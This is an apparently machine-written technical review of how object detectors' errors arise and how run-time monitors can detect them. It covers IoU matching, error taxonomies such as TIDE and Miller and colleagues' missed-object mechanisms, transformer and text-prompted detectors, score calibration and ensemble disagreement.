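# Detecting the errors of single-frame object detectors: methods, and the mistakes they miss

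## What an object detector reports and why its errors are silent

An object detector is a neural network trained to find every instance of certain kinds of object in an image and mark where each one is. Given a photograph of a street, it returns a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driverless cars, robots, surveillance systems and medical imaging software use detectors. Instead of camera images, some detectors take scans from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and return three-dimensional boxes.

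A single-frame detector processes one image or scan at a time and keeps no information from earlier ones. Such detectors make mistakes, and their output doesn't mark them. Researchers therefore build a monitor, a second component that checks the output for errors while the detector runs.

### From an image to a list of boxes

An example image shows a street with three parked cars, a cyclist, and a pedestrian stepping out between two of the cars. The image goes into a detector from the YOLO family, which *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors in industry.

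The first layers of the network turn the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers called activations. These respond to edges and textures and, deeper in the network, to larger patterns such as wheels or heads. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) gives the grid sizes for YOLOv8, an earlier member of the family. An input of 640 by 640 pixels yields an 80 by 80 grid for small objects, a 40 by 40 grid for medium objects and a 20 by 20 grid for large ones. Together the grids have 8,400 positions, which is also the number of candidate boxes that YOLO26 computes in its dense mode. Each candidate consists of four numbers that define the box and one score for every class.

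Nearly all of these candidates cover road, wall or sky and score close to 0. The software discards every candidate whose best score falls below a confidence threshold set by the developer. Several candidates usually survive around each real object, because neighbouring grid positions respond to the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-highest box that remains. The final list should hold three cars, a cyclist and a pedestrian.

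Other designs arrange the steps differently. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits the work into two stages. On an image of 1000 by 600 pixels, the first stage gives an "objectness" score to each of about 20,000 reference boxes, nine shapes at each grid position. The score separates objects of any class from background, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Removing duplicates leaves about 2,000 regions, and the second stage needs only the best 300 of them to assign classes. YOLO26 skips duplicate removal by default and instead uses a separate branch trained to produce one box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image. All these designs reduce thousands of candidates to a short list, with no record of the ones they discarded.

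### Scoring the list against labelled objects

To measure how good a detector is, people first draw boxes by hand around the objects in a set of test images. These boxes are the ground truth. A program then compares the detector's boxes with the ground truth, usually by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose the labelled box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box has the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6.

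Whether an IoU of 0.6 counts as a match depends on the threshold, which is set by convention. Most applications require 0.5. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7 for detecting runways in images from landing aircraft. The pedestrian's box is a true detection at 0.5, but at 0.7 it produces two errors. The box is a false detection because it matches no real object, and the pedestrian is a missed object because no box matches the label. Work on lidar often replaces IoU with the distance between the boxes' centres, measured along the ground. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) accepts up to 3 metres.

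Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a test set contains ten pedestrians and the detector reports eight pedestrian boxes, six of them correct, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. The detector has made two false detections and missed four pedestrians. If the confidence threshold is lowered, the detector reports more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

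Average precision condenses this trade-off into one number. The evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of that area over all classes. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, mAP is also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A perfect detector would score 100. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5, depending on their size. The largest detector in *GTR* (2026) reaches 59.4 with extra training images.

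The percentage of objects a detector finds is its recall at a fixed setting, which is easily confused with these figures. Zimmermann and colleagues measured recall for people by running a large YOLOv8 model on 2,693 COCO images containing 10,777 labelled persons, with the IoU and confidence thresholds both at 0.5. The detector found 64.3% of them, so about 3,850 people had no correct box. COCO has many small and half-hidden figures in crowds, and the rate for a car's camera could be quite different, but missed people are clearly not rare for a detector of this type.

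### Why the output does not show its errors

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways a detector's output can be wrong: an object is missing, a "ghost" object appears, the class is wrong, or the size is wrong. The matching rules count the last two errors as missing and ghost objects. A pedestrian labeled "car" counts as a missed pedestrian and a false car, and a box whose size is badly wrong fails the IoU test.

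All of these definitions depend on ground truth, which is unavailable during real use. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with monitoring ordinary systems, where a program can often measure the quantity it has to check. A speed limiter can read the speed, but a monitor for a detector would need to determine whether a pedestrian is there, which is the detector's own task.

The confidence score partly helps to identify false detections, since a box around a shadow appears in the output and a low score is a reason to doubt it. An overlooked pedestrian leaves no box or score in the final list, so the list for a street with three cars, a cyclist and an overlooked pedestrian can be identical to the list for a street with three cars and a cyclist. The candidates below the threshold sometimes include a weak box on the overlooked pedestrian. But a miss may leave no candidate at all, as Yatbaz and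 colleagues point out, or only one whose score is as low as those of thousands of candidates on empty road.

Researchers call such failures silent because the software that plans the vehicle's path receives a well-formed list, with nothing in it to signal that the vehicle should slow down. Detection errors can be fatal. In 2018, an automated Uber vehicle failed to detect and track a pedestrian with a bicycle correctly and killed her.

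### The monitor and its own errors

A monitor runs alongside the detector and produces a warning, or a suspicion score that becomes a warning above some threshold. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman call this introspection in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, and others call it run-time monitoring, self-assessment or integrity monitoring. The monitor can also be wrong, so its errors need to be distinguished from the detector's.

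| | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector**, which reports objects | Missed object: the pedestrian is there and has no correct box | False detection: a "pedestrian" box around a lamp post |
| **Monitor**, which reports detector errors | Missed error: the detector overlooked the pedestrian and no warning came | False alarm: a warning came and the detector had made no error of the kind in question |

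The technical literature uses "false negative" for both entries in the left column, sometimes in the same paragraph. The consequences differ as well. Dario and colleagues measure the monitor's two errors separately. Residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images it accepts, and availability cost is the proportion of safe images it wrongly rejects.

Many monitors score whole frames rather than single boxes. For these monitors, an error frame is one in which the detector missed at least one object that counts, and the monitor should give error frames higher suspicion scores than error-free ones. Researchers mostly report two measures of how well it does this.

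The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error frame scores higher than a randomly chosen error-free frame. If two error frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three error-free frames score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair an error frame with an error-free one. The error frame scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They add that the measure is less suitable when one kind of example is much more common than the other.

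AUROC does not depend on the warning threshold, but a working monitor needs one. The second measure is therefore the false-alarm rate at a fixed recall, which is the share of error-free frames the monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch, say, 95% of the error frames. In the example above, the threshold must be 0.4 to catch both error frames. The monitor then also flags the error-free frame at 0.6, so the false-alarm rate is one in three.

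Readers of the original papers may need to check which class counts as "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines a positive as an image that resembles the training data, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image mistaken for a familiar one. This corresponds to a missed error, not a false alarm.

*TRIM*, by Yatbaz and colleagues, reports both measures for monitors of CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on 6,019 scans from the driving dataset nuScenes. In 918 of the scans, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car. The best monitor, which used the detector's activations over several frames, had an AUROC of 0.704. This is well above chance, but the monitor would still be of little practical use at high recall, because to catch 95% of the scans with errors it also flagged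 76% of those without.

The same experiment included a monitor that used only confidence, treating a frame as suspicious when its highest score was low. Its AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than guessing, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects. A busy junction has more people to miss, and it is also more likely to contain a large, close vehicle that gets a very high score. Taking only the highest score per frame is crude, and the result does not rule out better uses of the scores. It does show that a detector can be confident about one object in a frame and still miss others.

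### What a monitor can use as evidence

Without ground truth, a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error. Surveys classify these signs in several ways, but most come from four sources.

The reported boxes are the easiest evidence of errors to obtain, because any detector provides their scores, sizes, positions and labels, even if its manufacturer keeps its inner workings secret. A pedestrian box wider than it is tall, or a car box floating above the horizon, is suspicious. Such evidence is better at exposing false detections than missed objects, since a missed object has no box to inspect.

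Activations do not have this limitation, because the network computes them for the whole image whether or not it reports a box. The usual approach is to run the detector on labelled data, record where it fails, and train a small second model to recognise the activation patterns that accompany failure. This requires access to the network's internals and examples of known failures, and the second model may do worse on failures unlike those examples.

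Comparing outputs across frames or sensors can reveal a detector's errors. If the detector reports a pedestrian in the first, second and fourth frames of a video but not in the third, the third is probably wrong. The same reasoning applies to two cameras with overlapping views, or to a camera and a lidar. In their earlier review, Yatbaz and colleagues identify a weakness of this method, which is that it assumes there are enough correct outputs to expose the incorrect ones. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, its outputs show no inconsistency. Extra sensors also cost money, and manufacturers may be reluctant to fit them for monitoring alone.

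Outside knowledge is anything the monitor's designers add that does not come from the detector or its sensor stream. Physics is one example, since a car cannot jump ten metres sideways between frames. Another is a description of the conditions the system was built for. Dario and colleagues check whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within a defined approach path, and whether image properties such as brightness fall within the range of the training images. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the detector's representation of the scene with that of DINO, a second neural network trained on a large body of images without human labels. Checks on conditions can raise false alarms and miss errors, because a detector can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

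### Recorded data and live warning

The same evidence has two uses. One is to find errors afterwards in recorded data, usually to correct the detector. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes how Hawke and colleagues did this with a pedestrian detector on a mobile robot. They used filters based on knowledge of the scene to find false detections, then retrained the detector on them to improve it for the robot's next pass through the same place. Work of this kind can use frames from after the error as well as before it, run slow models overnight, and have a person check the doubtful cases.

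The other job is to warn during use, when the monitor has only the present and past frames. A pedestrian detected in frame four reveals the miss in frame three, but only after frame three has passed. Cheng and colleagues consider a car whose detector runs at ten frames per second and stress that the car keeps moving between the error and its discovery. At 50 km/h it covers about 1.4 metres per frame. A live monitor must also finish its computation in the time between frames, and its warning must trigger some response, such as handing control to a human driver or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. A method that finds errors well in recordings may therefore find them too late, or run too slowly, to serve as a live monitor.

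## Choosing which errors the monitor must catch

Detector errors leave different kinds of evidence, so the designer of a monitor has to decide early which ones should trigger a warning. Any program that reads the detector's output can find two boxes on the same car, but a cyclist the detector missed doesn't appear in that output.

### Six types of error in the output

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley et al., 2020) sorts detector errors into six types. It needs only the reported boxes and the ground truth, so it works on any detector. A box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as a match, and a box with an IoU below 0.1 counts as lying on background.

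- Wrong class: the box overlaps an object by at least 0.5 but carries the label of another class.
- Poor location: the label is right, but the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5.
- Wrong class and poor location: the IoU is between 0.1 and 0.5 and the label is wrong too.
- Duplicate: the box would be correct, but a higher-scoring box has already matched the object.
- Background: the box overlaps every labelled object by 0.1 or less.
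- Missed: the object has no correct box, and none of the class or location errors accounts for it.

An object without a correct box can fall under four of these types, because a wrong label or a badly placed box also leaves the object unmatched. The "missed" type includes only the objects that the other types don't cover, so a monitor trained on that type alone would ignore many objects that have no correct box.

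To measure how much each error type matters, Bolya and colleagues start from the detector's original output, correct all errors of one type, and record the gain in mean average precision. They repeat this separately for each type. An older COCO tool corrected the types one after another, which overstated the importance of the types it corrected late. For Mask R-CNN, a successor to Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, removing the "missed" errors on COCO gains 7.0 points. Correcting locations gains 6.2, removing background boxes 4.1, correcting classes 3.3 and removing duplicates 0.2.

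These figures depend heavily on the IoU threshold. For the same boxes, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the gain from correcting locations from 6.2 to 18.1 points, while the gain for missed objects stays at 7.0. A designer who demands tight boxes will therefore get a monitor that deals mostly with badly placed ones. The gains also measure benchmark accuracy, not how dangerous the errors are.

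Some apparent errors are mistakes in the ground truth. Bolya and colleagues found that bad labels explained 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO and 30 of its 100 most confident location errors. In one image, the annotators had left some doughnuts unlabelled. A monitor trained on such data learns to reject correct boxes, and an evaluation on such data penalises it for accepting them.

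### Five ways to lose an object

The six types describe the detector's output but don't explain it. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces each missed object to the component that lost it. The paper studies detectors built on anchors, the grid of reference boxes that Faster R-CNN also uses. Such a detector proposes regions, adjusts each proposed box to fit more tightly, scores it for every class, and then removes duplicates. The paper identifies five mechanisms by which this process can miss an object.

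- No proposal: no proposed region overlaps the object well enough. In Faster R-CNN, either the proposals fit badly or the first stage gave the good ones too little objectness to keep them.
- Bad box adjustment: a proposal covered the object, but the adjustment moved the box off it.
- Confusion with another class: a well-placed box exists, but only a wrong class gets a high score.
- Confusion with background: well-placed boxes exist, but none of them has a high score for any class.
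- Suppression by a worse box: a well-placed box has a high score for the right class, but a worse-placed box scores higher still, and duplicate removal deletes the good one.

The last three come from the classifier, which assigns the scores. Miller and colleagues also attribute the suppression to it, because duplicate removal only works if better-placed boxes get higher scores.

Their identification algorithm takes one missed object at a time, along with all the boxes from inside the detector. It uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a score threshold of 0.3.

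1. Compare the object with every adjusted box. If at least one reaches an IoU of 0.5, keep the boxes that do and go to step 2. If none does, go to step 4.
2. If any kept box scores at least 0.3 for the right class, the diagnosis is suppression by a worse box.
3. Otherwise, if any kept box scores at least 0.3 for a wrong class, the diagnosis is confusion with another class. If none does, it is confusion with background.
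4. Compare the object with the original proposals. If at least one reaches an IoU of 0.5, the diagnosis is bad box adjustment. If none does, it is no proposal.

Suppose a detector misses a cyclist whose labelled box is 100 pixels wide. Two adjusted boxes of the same size lie nearby. Box A sits 15 pixels to the right of the label, which gives an IoU of 85/115, or 0.74. Box B sits 40 pixels to the right, with an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43. Box A scores 0.18 for "cyclist" and 0.12 for "pedestrian". Box B scores 0.55 for "cyclist". The detector reports only box B, which overlaps the cyclist too little to count as a detection. Step 1 keeps box A, whose scores are both below 0.3, so the diagnosis is confusion with background.

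If box A's "cyclist" score rises from 0.18 to 0.36 and nothing else changes, step 2 now gives suppression by a worse box. Boxes A and B overlap by 75/125, or 0.6, and B has the higher score, so duplicate removal deletes A. The output is still a single "cyclist" box at 0.55, so nobody reading it could distinguish the two cases.

Other changes to box A give the remaining diagnoses. If its "pedestrian" score were 0.41 instead of 0.12, the diagnosis would be confusion with another class, and a "pedestrian" box would appear in the output. If its IoU were 0.45 instead of 0.74, the algorithm would check the proposals next. A proposal with an IoU of 0.62 would mean bad box adjustment, while a best proposal of only 0.40 would mean that the detector never proposed the cyclist.

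The diagnosis also depends on the thresholds. With a score threshold of 0.15, the original example would already count as suppression. Because every step uses the ground truth, the algorithm can analyse recordings but cannot serve as a monitor.

### What Miller and colleagues found

Miller and colleagues applied the algorithm to Faster R-CNN and to RetinaNet, a one-stage detector that treats every anchor as a proposal. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN passes on 1,000 proposals and RetinaNet passes on 163,206. Of the four datasets they used, COCO and ExDark, a set of low-light photographs, contain images from the internet. iCubWorld shows a person rotating books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot. The subterranean set comes from robots in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its nine classes include survivors, backpacks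 and helmets.

| Dataset | Labelled objects | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet | Most common mechanism, with its share of the misses (Faster R-CNN; RetinaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,335 | 28.8% | 32.7% | Confusion with background (58%; 78%) |
| ExDark | 23,710 | 28.4% | 30.3% | Confusion with background (54%; 67%) |
| iCubWorld | 2,400 | 37.5% | 48.5% | Confusion with another class (56%; 64%) |
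| Subterranean | 5,428 | 17.2% | 16.5% | Confusion with background (83%; 95%) |

The paper elsewhere gives 30.0% for the same Faster R-CNN on COCO, a small discrepancy that does not affect the pattern.

On COCO, the classifier caused 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. Bad box adjustment caused at most 2.5% of either detector's misses. Missing proposals caused 20% of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 6% in RetinaNet, as expected, since only Faster R-CNN filters its proposals before classifying them. Larger feature-extracting networks hardly changed these shares.

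The errors on the two robot datasets differ from those on COCO and from each other. Miller and colleagues think the iCubWorld detectors confused classes because their training images rarely showed objects from the odd angles in that dataset. In the underground dataset, almost every miss was a confusion with background. An error analysis on COCO is therefore a poor guide to which errors a monitor must catch on a particular robot.

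The comparison is weakened by a difference in training data. The detectors used on three of the datasets were trained on COCO, but those used on the subterranean set were trained on about 28,000 images that the contest team collected. The low miss rate underground may be due in large part to that training, and class confusions may be rare partly because there were few classes.

### Why bad locations usually come from the classifier

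Miller and colleagues show that when a reported box sits half off a cyclist, the component that adjusts boxes is usually not the cause. They ran TIDE on the same COCO misses and found that 41.6% of Faster R-CNN's and 39.5% of RetinaNet's were location errors, with or without a wrong class. Only 47% and 52%, respectively, were of the "missed" type.

Bad adjustments and missing proposals together account for just 6% of RetinaNet's misses. Even if all of these misses were location errors, the classifier would still have caused about 85% of RetinaNet's location errors. Under the same worst-case assumption, the classifier would have caused a little under half of Faster R-CNN's location errors, but Miller and colleagues traced those errors individually and found that it caused most of them.

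This happens because the output shows only the boxes that scored higher than their neighbours. In the cyclist example, the detector produced a good box, A, and a poor one, B. The classifier gave B the higher score, so the output looks like a failure to locate the cyclist. A monitor might catch this error by checking whether the reported box's edges fit the image, or by comparing the box with its discarded neighbours, which also show where the cyclist is.

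### What each mechanism leaves behind

Confusion with background is the most common mechanism on three of the four datasets. It leaves at least one well-placed box with a low score, which a monitor can use. Two-stage detectors may provide a second signal, because the first stage has already rated the region as likely to contain an object. Miller and colleagues suggest that a warning system could look for regions with high objectness and no reported box.

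They did not build such a monitor, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. They report that the proposal stage worked correctly in every case of confusion with background. But the algorithm gives that diagnosis only when a well-placed box exists, so in Faster R-CNN the first stage must nearly always have kept a suitable proposal. A designer needs to know how many regions with a proposal but no reported box contain nothing of interest. COCO has about seven labelled objects per image and Faster R-CNN makes 1,000 proposals, so most proposals without a reported box are harmless. A bench or a dustbin may also get high objectness when the detector has no class for it. RetinaNet has no proposal stage, so it does not provide this signal.

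When duplicate removal deletes a box and keeps a worse one, the deleted box has a score above the threshold. The software could log the boxes that duplicate removal deletes and flag those that differ a lot in position from the box that survived. Many harmless duplicates would also differ somewhat, so the cut-off would need tuning on labelled data.

When the detector confuses an object with another class, it still outputs a box in the right place. The correct class may score only slightly lower than the chosen one, and the label may change from one frame to the next. When the detector adjusts a proposal badly, the adjusted box lies unusually far from the proposal, but this happens so rarely that it hardly justifies a separate check.

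When the detector misses an object because it never proposed a box for it, the monitor has the least evidence to work with. It has no box to examine at any stage, so it has to use the activations directly or rely on another frame or sensor. Missing proposals accounted for one in five of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO, and a monitor that works only from candidate boxes cannot catch these.

### Detection transformers

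Miller and colleagues left transformers to future work, and many newer detectors are transformers. A detection transformer, such as the original DETR, starts with a fixed set of queries, several hundred in most later versions. Each query is a list of numbers that the network refines layer by layer and then turns into one box with class scores. DETR and its close relatives do not remove duplicate boxes afterwards, so they cannot lose a good box through duplicate removal.

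Low scores are harder to interpret in detection transformers. Training matches each labelled object to exactly one query and teaches the model to predict "background" for all the others. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) show in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* that, as a result, one query per object learns a meaningful score, while the others learn scores near zero even though many of them place their boxes well.

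They also derive the total score for all object classes that minimises the training loss. For a query with probability *P* of being the one matched to an object, this score is *P* / (*P* + *w*(1 − *P*)), where *w* is the weight that training gives to background, for example 0.1. A query with an even chance of a match should score 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, and one with a 1% chance should score 0.01/0.109, or 0.09. An obvious pedestrian may therefore have one box at 0.9 and several well-placed boxes below 0.1.

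A low-scoring, well-placed box therefore means little by itself in a transformer, but it becomes suspicious when no reported box lies nearby. Park and colleagues also found that when the detector is uncertain about an image, the main query's score rises less and the spare queries' scores fall less, so the gap between them is smaller. *Reading Decoder Trajectories* (2026) describes another possible sign. In a street scene with many small traffic lights, well-supported queries settled on one place over the last four layers, while weakly supported ones moved back and forth. This single example does not show how many misses the movement would reveal.

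Transformer detectors still confuse classes. *EIVE* (2026) examined DETR boxes that overlapped an object by more than 0.9 but had the wrong label. Some of the queries that produced these boxes relied on the surroundings. When they gave more weight to pillows or wooden boards, the model tended to predict "bed". A monitor that checks only the box's position would miss such errors.

The mix of errors can also shift when a developer changes the detector. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) added the same feature-processing module to two detectors. The module mainly reduced false detections in Mask R-CNN. In RT-DETR, a fast transformer, it reduced missed objects but increased false detections, because it generally raised scores. The best confidence threshold moved from 0.45 to 0.55 in one case, so a monitor tuned to the old scores would need retuning.

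### Good boxes with bad scores

Recent work on other designs supports the view that detectors lose objects mainly through their scores. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, took the top 300 candidate boxes from each of four detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOX, RF-DETR and OWLv2. Ignoring the labels, they measured the share of COCO objects that had at least one candidate with an IoU of 0.5 or more. The share was between 92% and 98% for objects of at least 1,024 pixels in area, and between 83% and 93% when smaller objects were included.

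Bui and colleagues then trained each detector further on 185 images from a narrow domain, as a company might before deployment, and tested it on objects outside the new list of classes. OWLv2's candidate boxes still covered 78% of these objects, down from 98%, but its average precision on them fell from 55.6 to 7.2. The training damaged its ability to name the objects much more than its ability to locate them. Only OWLv2 allowed this comparison, because the other three detectors no longer had their old class labels.

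YOLOX still produced many of the lost boxes but ranked them too low. When Bui and colleagues searched all 8,400 candidates instead of the top 300, they recovered 87% to 92% of the loss at an IoU of 0.5. At 0.7 they recovered only about half, because many boxes had also moved. TIDE uses only the final output, so it counts an object as missed whether or not the network still produced a box for it.

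These experiments raise a question that any designer has to settle: does missing an object count as an error if the detector has no class for it? Under the usual scoring rules, a detector trained on cars and pedestrians makes no error when it ignores a mattress on the road, even though this could endanger the car's passengers. If the monitor is to catch such misses, the designer needs test images with these objects labelled, which the usual test sets lack.

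Distance also lowers scores. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) found that many correctly boxed distant objects score only 0.3 to 0.6. On VisDrone, a set of drone images, more than 80% of distant boxes were still correct at scores down to 0.5. A developer using a threshold of 0.9 could lower it for distant objects and recover many misses without a separate monitor.

A competing label can cause a similar problem. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the system found 79.5% of trailers and 77% of pedestrians in the camera images. Yet its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.009 for trailers and 0.637 for pedestrians. On many trailers, the label "truck" scored higher than "trailer", in one example with a score of 0.95. The trailers' length also reduced precision, because an estimate based on the visible end puts the centre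 of a 12-metre vehicle too far from its true position.

### Detectors that take text prompts

Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever the user describes in words, so the choice of words can cause errors, which Miller and colleagues did not have to consider. *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) gives an example in which the detector OWL-ViT produced the same box for a person at a food truck under two prompts, but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". At a threshold of 0.10, the detector misses the person when the prompt is "human".

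Across 30 classes on COCO, the average gap between the best and the worst equivalent wording ranged from 5 points of average precision for OWLv2 to 23 for Grounding DINO. Some of the wordings are debatable. When Thakur and Singhal kept only those that two human raters had accepted from the start, OWL-ViT's gap shrank from 20 points to 8, but Grounding DINO's fell only to 22.

A monitor could run the detector with several wordings and treat differing results as a warning. This should help with false detections. When Thakur and Singhal queried OWL-ViT for classes that were absent from the image, 3.6% of the queries still returned a box, often with some wordings but not others. It helps much less with misses. On LVIS, a dataset with over 1,200 classes, OWL-ViT found about 71% of the objects in the 30 classes tested, yet pairs of wordings gave the same result 98.6% of the time on whether an object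 was there. Most of the missed objects were missed under every wording. Each extra wording also requires another full run of the detector.

On street scenes, the choice of prompt can greatly change how many obstacles an open-vocabulary detector misses. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested detectors on 179 real images, each with one labelled obstacle. YOLO-World missed 46 obstacles with the prompt "object on the street" and 170 with "obstacle on the street". The first prompt produced 197 false detections and the second produced one, so a designer who counted only false detections would have chosen the prompt that missed nearly all the obstacles.

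Mütze and colleagues also inserted generated objects at 2,000 random positions in each of several street scenes. Grounding DINO's misses clustered in particular parts of the image, even when the inserted object was always a robot. Position mattered more than the kind of object. But these areas changed with the scene, the prompt and the model, so a designer cannot map them once and set the monitor to treat the same parts of every image as unreliable.

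### Errors, traces and consequences

For a vehicle, a sensible target is any object in its path that has no correct box, whatever TIDE type the error is. The monitor can usually ignore duplicates. The table combines the types and mechanisms. Its last column is a judgement about a typical road vehicle. A robot that has to grasp a cup would need a different judgement, because a slightly misplaced box could make it miss the cup.

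| Error | Trace for a monitor | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object, no proposal | No candidate box; perhaps activations, another frame or another sensor | The vehicle continues as if the road were clear |
| Missed object, confused with background | Well-placed box with a low score and no reported box nearby; in two-stage detectors, high objectness | The vehicle continues as if the road were clear |
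| Missed object, suppressed by a worse box | Deleted box that differs in position from the surviving one | The vehicle reacts, but to the wrong position |
| Missed object, bad box adjustment | Large shift between the proposal and the adjusted box | The vehicle reacts to the wrong position or not at all |
| Wrong class | Close second score; label that changes between frames or wordings | The vehicle sees an obstacle but may predict its movement wrongly |
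| Poor location | Discarded boxes nearby that fit better; size or position that changes abruptly | The vehicle misjudges the distance or the free space |
| Background box (false detection) | Low score, implausible size or position, no support from another frame or sensor | The vehicle brakes or swerves for nothing |
| Duplicate | Two overlapping boxes with the same label | Usually little; the vehicle may count one object as two |
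| Object outside the detector's classes | Candidate box or high objectness without a matching class | The vehicle may hit an obstacle that its detector was never meant to report |

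## Checking the boxes the detector does report

False detections, wrong classes and poor locations all leave a box in the output, so a monitor can estimate how likely each box is to be correct. The detector's own confidence score is a rough estimate of this.

### The confidence threshold

The simplest check rejects every box whose score falls below a threshold, but the right threshold differs between detectors. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, 2023) found the threshold for each detector that best balanced missed objects, false detections and poorly located boxes on COCO. It was about 0.70 for Faster R-CNN and about 0.30 for ATSS, a one-stage detector, so a box with a score of 0.5 would be rejected if it came from Faster R-CNN but kept if it came from ATSS. With these thresholds, each detector reported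 about six boxes per image, close to the average of 7.3 labelled objects. Without a threshold, ATSS reported 86 boxes per image.

No confidence threshold removes errors that the detector makes with high confidence. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) traces overconfidence partly to training labels, which express no uncertainty because the target is always 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The paper gives the example of a medical system that sends only low-confidence predictions for review, so a wrong prediction with a high score never reaches the reviewer.

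### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of 100 boxes with a score near 0.3, about 30 should be correct. To measure the mismatch, an evaluator sorts the boxes into bins by score and finds the gap between each bin's precision and its mean score. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) gives the usual formula, which weights each bin's gap by its share of the boxes and adds them up. Ten bins are common, but two are enough for a made-up example with ten boxes.

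| Bin | Scores | Mean score | Correct boxes | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20. Nearly all of it comes from the upper bin, where the detector is overconfident.

Scores can have a low calibration error without being useful to a monitor. Four of the ten boxes are correct, so if the software gave every box a score of 0.4, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the scores would no longer separate correct boxes from wrong ones. A monitor mainly needs correct boxes to score higher than wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

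Junk boxes also distort the total error. Suppose the detector reports ten more boxes on empty road, all with a score of 0. The lower bin now holds 14 boxes with a mean score of 0.086 and a precision of 0.071. The total error drops from 0.20 to 0.10, although the original scores are as misleading as before. Oksuz and colleagues demonstrated this effect with one-pixel dummy boxes and recommend discarding low-scoring boxes before measuring. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports the objection that such cut-offs lose information about detectors that give reasonable boxes low scores.

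The usual formula ignores how well a box fits the object. Oksuz and colleagues therefore multiply each bin's precision by the mean IoU of its correct boxes. If the three correct boxes in the upper bin have a mean IoU of 0.8, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.40. By this measure, Faster R-CNN had a calibration error of 43.3% on 45,000 images from a different collection than its training data. A linear correction of the scores, fitted on separate labelled images, cut the error to 17.7%. The correction changed only the scores, not the boxes, so the detector's overall error rate, which combines missed objects, false detections and poor locations, stayed at 74.7%.

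A single calibration figure for the whole image can also miss local errors. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) points out that precision may vary between parts of the image. A detector could be overconfident near the edges and underconfident in the centre and still look calibrated overall. A detector's stated uncertainty about position can be miscalibrated too, just as its scores can. In *Can We Trust You?* (2019), Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues found it badly calibrated in a lidar detector, though recalibration helped considerably.

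### Disagreement between runs

Another sign of error is an output that changes when it should not. Dropout sampling switches off a random share of the activations on each run, so the same image gives slightly different boxes and scores. An ensemble runs several separately trained detectors on the image. A monitor can also mirror the image, run the detector again, flip the new boxes back and compare them with the old ones.

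Suppose four runs give a lamp post "pedestrian" scores of 0.81, 0.35, 0.66 and 0.22, and give a real pedestrian 0.84, 0.80, 0.86 and 0.82. The two boxes look equally trustworthy after the first run, but after four the lamp post stands out because its scores vary much more.

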